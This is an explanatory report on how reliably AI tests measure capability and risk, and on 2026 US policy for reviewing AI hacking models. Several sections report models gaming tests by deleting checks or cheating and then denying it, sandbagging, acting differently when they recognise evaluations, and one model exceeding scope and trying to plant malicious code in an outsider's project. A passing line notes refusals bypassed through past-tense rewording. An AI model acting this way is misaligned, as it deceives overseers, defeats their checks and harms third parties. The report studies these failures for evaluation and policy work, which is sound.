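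Adding tasks may not be enough to rank AI agents reliably. An agent's results depend partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses nearly 30,000 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, and points out that a model's fit with a particular benchmark or scaffold can change its ranking. If a model happens to work well with the scaffold a leaderboard uses, adding a thousand tasks to that leaderboard will measure the model's advantage more precisely but won't remove it.

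### What makes a score too high or too low?

A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for problems that push scores in one direction. Suppose a model can solve half of a certain kind of task, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it has memorised those answers. It will get all of the memorised tasks right and half of the others, for a score of 20% + 40% = 60%. The true figure of 50% is outside the margin of error, which runs from 53% to 67%. A bigger test with the same share of leaked tasks would narrow that range and make the wrong score look more certain.

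Contamination of this kind can happen without any intent to cheat. GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, is well built in many respects, but Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same type. They also describe a slower process, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise a popular benchmark's scores until their models suit that benchmark especially well. Held-out tasks, which evaluators keep secret, reduce contamination. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

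Models can also pass a test without doing the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, lists several ways this happens. A model may look up the answers online, delete the checks its code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can block some of these methods, but they have to read the records of what the model did to know whether the score is genuine.

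Weak elicitation makes scores too low. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks, but the scoring program rejects one in six of its correct answers because of their format. Its score falls to 50%. Desai and colleagues found that their rankings agreed poorly with those in an older dataset on four benchmarks that required free-form answers to match a label exactly. They traced this to differences in prompting, although only three models appeared in both datasets. A model may also score too low because a provider serves it in a compressed form or with faulty settings. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

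Testers trying to bring out a model's best performance can inflate the score if they adjust prompts until it stops rising, because they partly fit the prompts to the test tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only from the other 20–30%. On a test of 200 tasks, that leaves 40 to 60 for the reported score, and the margin of error on a score of 60% grows to between 12 and 15 points. It is therefore hard to get a score that is both precise and carefully elicited from a small benchmark. The guidance treats the percentages as a starting point, since a larger benchmark can use a smaller share of its tasks for tuning.

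Once a test is saturated, meaning that the best models all score near 100%, it can't show whether the next model is slightly better or ten times better, and officials may think that progress has slowed. A test that is too hard can also mislead them, because models improve for a long time while scoring near zero and then seem to gain the ability suddenly.

Which of these errors is more dangerous depends on the decision. If a government is deciding whether to trust an AI system with medical advice, the dangerous mistake is a score that is too high, so a cautious evaluator should try harder to rule out contamination. The evaluator should try harder to rule out weak elicitation if the government is deciding whether a model could help attackers, because a score that is too low is then the dangerous mistake.

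### The evaluation gap

Many tests are also simpler than the work they are meant to represent. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

In one software study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. A test that only checked whether the code ran would have missed this work. In another study, experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks.

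Other studies found harmful behaviour that benchmarks missed. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Tests of safeguards can also miss failures, because nobody can try every wording. Researchers got around some models' refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

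All this evidence dates from before December 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The studies also don't give a general rate for converting test scores into real performance, but they do show that scores can overstate or understate it. Clean, well-defined tasks tend to make a system look more useful than it is, while short tests with little elicitation can make it look safer than it is. A separate problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. A model's accuracy when working alone also does not reliably predict how well a person will do with its help, so a benchmark can't replace an uplift study.

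Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing results from before and after release and using the differences to improve the tests. For example, if monitoring showed that an AI system's code worked but that users often misunderstood and misapplied it, evaluators could add a test of how readable the code was. This takes longer than publishing a new benchmark, and it depends on companies sharing what they learn from real use.

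### What should a policymaker ask about a reported result?

Test reports often leave out the details that readers need to judge them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Until they do, officials can ask the evaluator directly:

- What exactly are you claiming, and which tasks did the model perform?
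- How many independent tasks were there, how often did you run each one, and what is the margin of error?
- If you are comparing models, did they get the same tasks, tools and computing time?
- How would a skilled person, an older model or existing software do on this test?
- Could the model have seen the tasks in training or found the answers during the test?
- How hard did you try to bring out the model's best performance, and were its safeguards on?
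- If you say the model can't do something, how many times did it try?
- What evidence do you have that this score predicts what happens in real use?

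## Can a test be trusted when the model knows it is being tested?

Even a test with valid tasks, a small margin of error and careful elicitation can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and four colleagues, was an early systematic study of this ability. The researchers gathered 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, covering both benchmarks and real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real interaction, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be one 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The model and the people both did better with records of agents at work than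 with ordinary chats.

The experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. At least one model had already done so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, spontaneously reasoned that it might be in a test while searching for information in a text.

### How often do models recognise a test?

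Models have come to recognize tests more often as they have improved. In open-weight models, this recognition rises predictably with size, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at recognizing tests than earlier models, and about six months later Mythos Preview appeared to be better still, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes.

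How often a model seems to recognise a test depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They can ask the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or look for signs in its internal activity. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AISI ran simulated hacking challenges to see whether models would stay within their instructions (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for this in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the purpose 45% of the time.

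Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse.

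### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares one set of safety tests with similar situations in real use. The tests measured how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, although people usually worry that models behave better in tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

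Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. How often a model mentions being in a test may therefore be a poor guide to how much the test distorts its behaviour.

A small experiment found that Claude Fable 5.2 followed the more familiar pattern of behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the line revealed what the test was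 measuring as well as that it was a test. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried the line on only one, fairly obvious trap. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so its low cheating rate on most of peralice's other traps may partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test could also deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can lead to weaker safeguards. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems along with a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well.

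Sandbagging is hard to detect because a model that underperforms on purpose looks much like a weak one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere had one team train five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models from their answers, internal activity and response to further training, but could not do so reliably. Further training, even on a single correct example, brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

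That ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone trying to establish whether a model is deceptive. It matters less to an official who only needs to know what the model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one regardless of why the other was lower. But to get that higher score, evaluators need permission to train the model and a correct example to train it on, which they may not have for a task nobody has solved. In both experiments, researchers gave the model a reason to sandbag or trained it to do so, so the results show that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but they don't show how often it happens.

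### Better conduct or a recognised test?

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of several models, which had internet access and ran with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

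Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked because it mistakenly believed the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the situation in a simulator and adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, so a test that only asked the model about right and wrong would have missed the problem. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

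The researchers then built 100 simulated challenges and ran eight models through them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not attempting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
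| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI does not rule that out, but says it cannot confidently credit training because the models' awareness of being tested rose at the same time.

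The two explanations predict the same test scores but different behaviour in real use. Evaluators could compare attack rates between runs where the model mentioned a test and runs where it didn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger experiment would change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested, as peralice tried to do on a small scale.

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Astra's results are even harder to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said its tools were returning fake results. A model that believes its target is fake may attack more readily than it would attack a real one, in which case the test would overstate the danger. Astra's attacks still went beyond its instructions. They also complicate OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked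 the honeypots in OpenAI's own simulation, because Astra attacked in almost a third of runs when the temptations were different.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said a real person was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised what the evaluators are looking for.

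### What happens to the value of the test?

In the earlier numerical example, 10% of models were dangerous, a test caught 90% of those, and restricting a model was justified if its chance of being dangerous was above 5%. Suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the test catches only 50% of the dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 dangerous ones and 720 safe ones now pass. A model that passes has a 50 ÷ 770, or 6.5%, chance of being dangerous, which is above the 5% threshold. Restriction is therefore justified whether a model passes or fails, so the test no longer has any value for this decision.

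Officials who don't know that the catch rate has fallen will keep following the test, and the losses will rise:

| Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a negative result | Loss per model if officials follow the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 2.35 |
| 70% | 4.0% | 4.25 |
| 62% | 5.0% | about 5 |
| 50% | 6.5% | 6.15 |

Restricting every model without a test would mean a loss of 5 per model, so relying on a test that catches 50% of dangerous models is worse than having no test. The test stops being useful once its catch rate falls to about 62%, which would happen if just under a third of the dangerous models it used to catch recognised it and passed.

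False alarms do less damage in this example. If the test still caught 90% of dangerous models but cleared only 60% of safe ones, because some misbehaved when they thought the test was a game, the loss would be 3.25 per model, and the test would still be worth having. When a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a restriction, evaluators should worry more about models that behave too well during tests than about those that misbehave, though the balance could differ with another ratio.

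### Measurement that changes what it measures

A developer that knows which tests matter can also adapt to them, with or without the model's help. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how others will assess them start pursuing the measure rather than the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies this to AI, using Volkswagen as its main precedent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. AI developers could do the same, but models can also learn to suit a test without anyone intending it.

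In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A score on such a task partly measures how well a model exploits the scoring.

Gasser and colleagues argue that replacing a worn-out benchmark with a harder one is necessary but doesn't address the cause. They want oversight bodies to check routinely whether their tests still track the intended risks. Warning signs include a benchmark that saturates abruptly, top models whose scores bunch together, and test gains that don't appear in real results. Under their proposal, every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone revalidated it, and evaluators with different incentives would check each other's work. They also want separate measures instead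 of one combined score, so that an improvement in one area can't hide a decline in another.

Gasser and colleagues argue convincingly that the tests need to be inspected, but they overstate how automatic the decay is. They write as though models adapt while taking a test. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and adaptation happens when developers train a later version on similar tasks or choose between versions by their scores, both of which they can limit. The warning signs are also ambiguous, since a benchmark can saturate because models really have improved. Using several tests adds little protection if a model recognises all of them. Two tests that each miss half of the dangerous models would together miss a quarter if their errors were independent, but half if both missed the same models.

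### Would more realistic tests help?

If models recognise tests because they look artificial, evaluators can make the tests more like real work. UK AISI has built simulations of coding work inside an AI company. When it used them to test three Anthropic models in 2025, it found no sabotage of safety research, but it acknowledged that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In April 2026 it reported that all the models it had tested, including Mythos Preview, could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to.

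Safety also limits how realistic a test can be. In the July incident, the live internet connection that made the test realistic also let the models reach real people. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests. It ran its follow-up experiments in a simulator, which was safe but so artificial that Astra called the results fake in most runs. Better simulators can reduce this trade-off, but they have to improve as fast as models get better at detecting them.

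### Could evidence from inside the model settle it?

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in that activity, instead of relying on what the model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the same scale in Needham's experiment.

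A probe can reveal awareness that a model never mentions, but a score of 0.7 leaves many errors, and the probe may be picking up differences in wording or format. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model distinguishes tests from real use, not that it acts on the difference. To study whether it does, researchers can strengthen or weaken the internal activity linked to that distinction and see whether behaviour changes. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem did this in 2025 and found that it changed how readily models complied with requests. This method comes closest to the experiment needed to follow up AISI's results, but altering the activity may also change other things about the model.

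### Can real use expose what a test misses?

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions from cars on the road, where the cars' software no longer detected a test. Comparing how AI models behave in tests and in real use serves a similar purpose, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged later, under monitoring.

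Such checks find a problem only after the model has had a chance to cause it, so they suit frequent, reversible failures better than rare catastrophes. They also depend on monitors, which are often other AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic has concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

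The original problem can also arise in real use, when a model mistakes real work for a simulation. OpenAI found that a model did this in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic. That share is small, but at the same rate, 100,000 sessions would include 760 in which the model might not take the consequences seriously.

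## How did measurements of hacking ability shape US policy in 2026?

Despite their weaknesses, tests of hacking ability helped to reverse a US policy in 2026. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful AI systems to test them for safety and share the results with the government. Anthropic then announced a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, and on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable hacking models before release. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, calls the reversal "a full circle".

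### What Anthropic measured and what it decided

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and would instead give it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

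Anthropic mostly cited demonstrations as evidence. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. For many of the others, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Outsiders therefore could not check most of the claim in April.

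Anthropic also lacked a good benchmark for the ability that worried it most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks. No public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure it. Anthropic's framework had no capability level for hacking either, so no threshold required the company to hold the model back, and it made a judgement based on examples instead.

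Harder benchmarks appeared over the following month, and Anthropic reported the results on 22 May.

| Benchmark | Design | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | Ran arbitrary code in 21 cases | The only other model to succeed did so in 2, with a proprietary scaffold |
| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws, two hours for each, some security protections off | 157 successes | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
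| SCONE-bench | 12 flawed financial contracts on a blockchain, best of eight attempts | Took $35 million in a simulation | About $20 million for the next-best model tested |

The lead on ExploitGym is far too large to be chance. Anthropic ran its own models on both of the first two benchmarks, though the ExploitBench team checked its results. The 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks, but closer to 27% of the achievable ones, because ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. The dollar figure is less informative, because one valuable contract among the 12 can change the total a great deal. These results support Anthropic's decision, but they arrived more than six weeks after it.

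### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute published the first detailed tests by a government. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

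A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation could easily be luck. The successes on the second matter more, because even one shows that the model can complete it.

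Neither simulation included people defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This claim is much narrower than the one about every major operating system and browser, but the two don't conflict, because finding a flaw in a program is different from getting through a defended network.

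The institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI hacking ability took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

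In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for November, about seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months), so the two intervals overlap. Many of the scores came from the developers' own reports, so the index is less independent than one might expect from the number of benchmarks.

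Epoch AI says some people had seen little difference between the two models because several early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. No public benchmark was hard enough to measure this skill, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded in their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending on finding flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly tried several AI scanners before they used Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one program, and an unusually heavily audited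 one, so this result can't settle how well the model finds flaws in general. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in this area lies mainly in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms.

If older models were already good at finding software flaws, restricting one new model does less to keep flaws hidden than Anthropic's announcement implied. If the new model is mainly better at writing exploits, attacks can come sooner after a flaw is discovered, so software makers and users have less time to release and install fixes.

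### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

Officials reacted before most of these measurements existed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about Mythos, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive met Bessent and the White House chief of staff. By the end of the month, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, had access to the model, as did CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

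In early May CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, while the White House drafted an executive order under which the government would ask developers for access to their most advanced models for 90 days. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

He signed a shorter version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models hack. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.

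Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for at most 30 days ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners". Some press accounts describe the period differently. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for example, calls it 30 days of "pre-public access". The difference would have been large for Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model to the public, so a 30-day period before public release would never have begun. Under the order's wording, the government would have had access before the first partners, many of whom had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April.

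The order also bars reading this section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can release a covered model without showing it to anyone. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman pointed out that the NSA makes this designation with a test that developers can neither see nor contest.

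Ten days later the government showed that it had other ways to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards. The order's promise not to require licences applied only to its own section on AI models and did not limit the government's existing powers.

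### What moved the policy?

The dates rule out some explanations for the order of 2 June.

| Event | When it became public | Could it have influenced the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's examples of zero-days | 7 April | Yes |
| First British tests | April | Yes |
| Second British tests | May | Yes, but officials were already working on a policy |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym results for Mythos Preview | By 22 May | Only the final version, at most |
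| Epoch AI's review | 11 June | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July | No |

There is good evidence that the Mythos findings put the issue on the agenda. An administration that had rejected safety testing changed its position within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber office held two meetings in late April with technology companies and trade groups about the risks from advanced models, including Mythos Preview. The order's testing process also covers only hacking, the ability that had alarmed officials, not biological weapons or loss of control. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, consider Mythos one of several factors that sped up the order. Another was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a second model with advanced hacking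 skills.

Even so, officials were probably persuaded by the examples rather than by any particular score. A flaw that survived 27 years of expert review is easier for a bank chief or a minister to understand than a position on an index. The NSA and CAISI may also have run their own tests and kept the results private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a contract dispute. The NSA, at least, seems to have given the model's capabilities more weight than the dispute.

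Measurements explain the terms of the order less well. Between the cancelled signing and the final version twelve days later, the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30. Nobody had found in that time that the models were less dangerous, and the results Anthropic published on 22 May suggested the opposite. Industry had complained about the draft. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition, welcomed the cut because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases". Lobbying and competition with China explain the shorter period much better than any test does.

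Participation under the order may be voluntary partly for legal reasons. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president has no clear power to make companies submit their models without a law from Congress. This can't be the whole explanation, since Biden's order required developers to share test results, and the export controls of June showed how much pressure the government could apply without a new law.

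Politics also affected who would do the testing. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, disagreed about this in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the decision to the NSA and made Commerce an adviser.

The July break-in came too late to influence the order, but it increased the pressure on the framework that officials were writing under that order. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the incidents made it harder for the public to trust a review process it could not see.

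### What the secret framework covers

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only the tests and the threshold are classified, not the framework, but an official told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

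Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The last two terms have no clear definition. During the review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

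A threshold tied to the state of the art moves whenever the best models improve. If the NSA applied it literally, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would be covered in April 2026 but might not be a year later, when better models existed, even if it could do just as much damage. A threshold fixed at a dangerous level of capability does not have this problem. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that a model can look harmless alone but become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software, so he wants officials to judge the whole system. Defining that system too narrowly will let dangerous systems escape testing, while defining it too broadly will create more work than the few people able to test them can handle.

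The framework excludes open-weight models, although the order does not. Nvidia took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, who supports open models, had met Trump the week before. These contacts are consistent with lobbying but do not prove it. Open-weight models also lag some months behind the best closed ones in hacking. But Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, so the exception may soon matter more. Officials could test an open model before its release as easily as a closed one, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

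### Who can check a classified threshold?

Secrecy keeps a hacking test's tasks out of AI training data, so the test stays useful for longer. It also avoids showing attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most.

These reasons apply best to the tasks themselves, less well to the threshold, and least well to the rules about who takes part and how the government protects a company's model. Companies that submit models can also work out roughly where the threshold is. If the NSA designates a company's new model but not the slightly weaker one before it, the company knows that the threshold lies between them. Start-ups outside the process don't get this information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

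The law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the European Union, unlike the United States, publishes its criteria. Anyone can read the EU's threshold for computing power and argue about it, but computing power is only a rough guide to how well a model hacks. The American threshold is based on hacking ability itself, but only the people who set it are in a position to notice if it is too high or too low.

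Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Associated Press that so much discretion could also let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Anyone who hadn't seen the test would find it hard to tell an unfair designation from a fair one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models."

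The classified process may also have reduced the number of public measurements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd raised the reports in a letter that month. CAISI's public findings covered more than a secret hacking benchmark would, so if the pause lasted, researchers and other governments lost information unrelated to the threshold.

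On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The groups accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but they want it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. The groups did not ask for the test tasks, so the best argument for secrecy doesn't apply to their main request.

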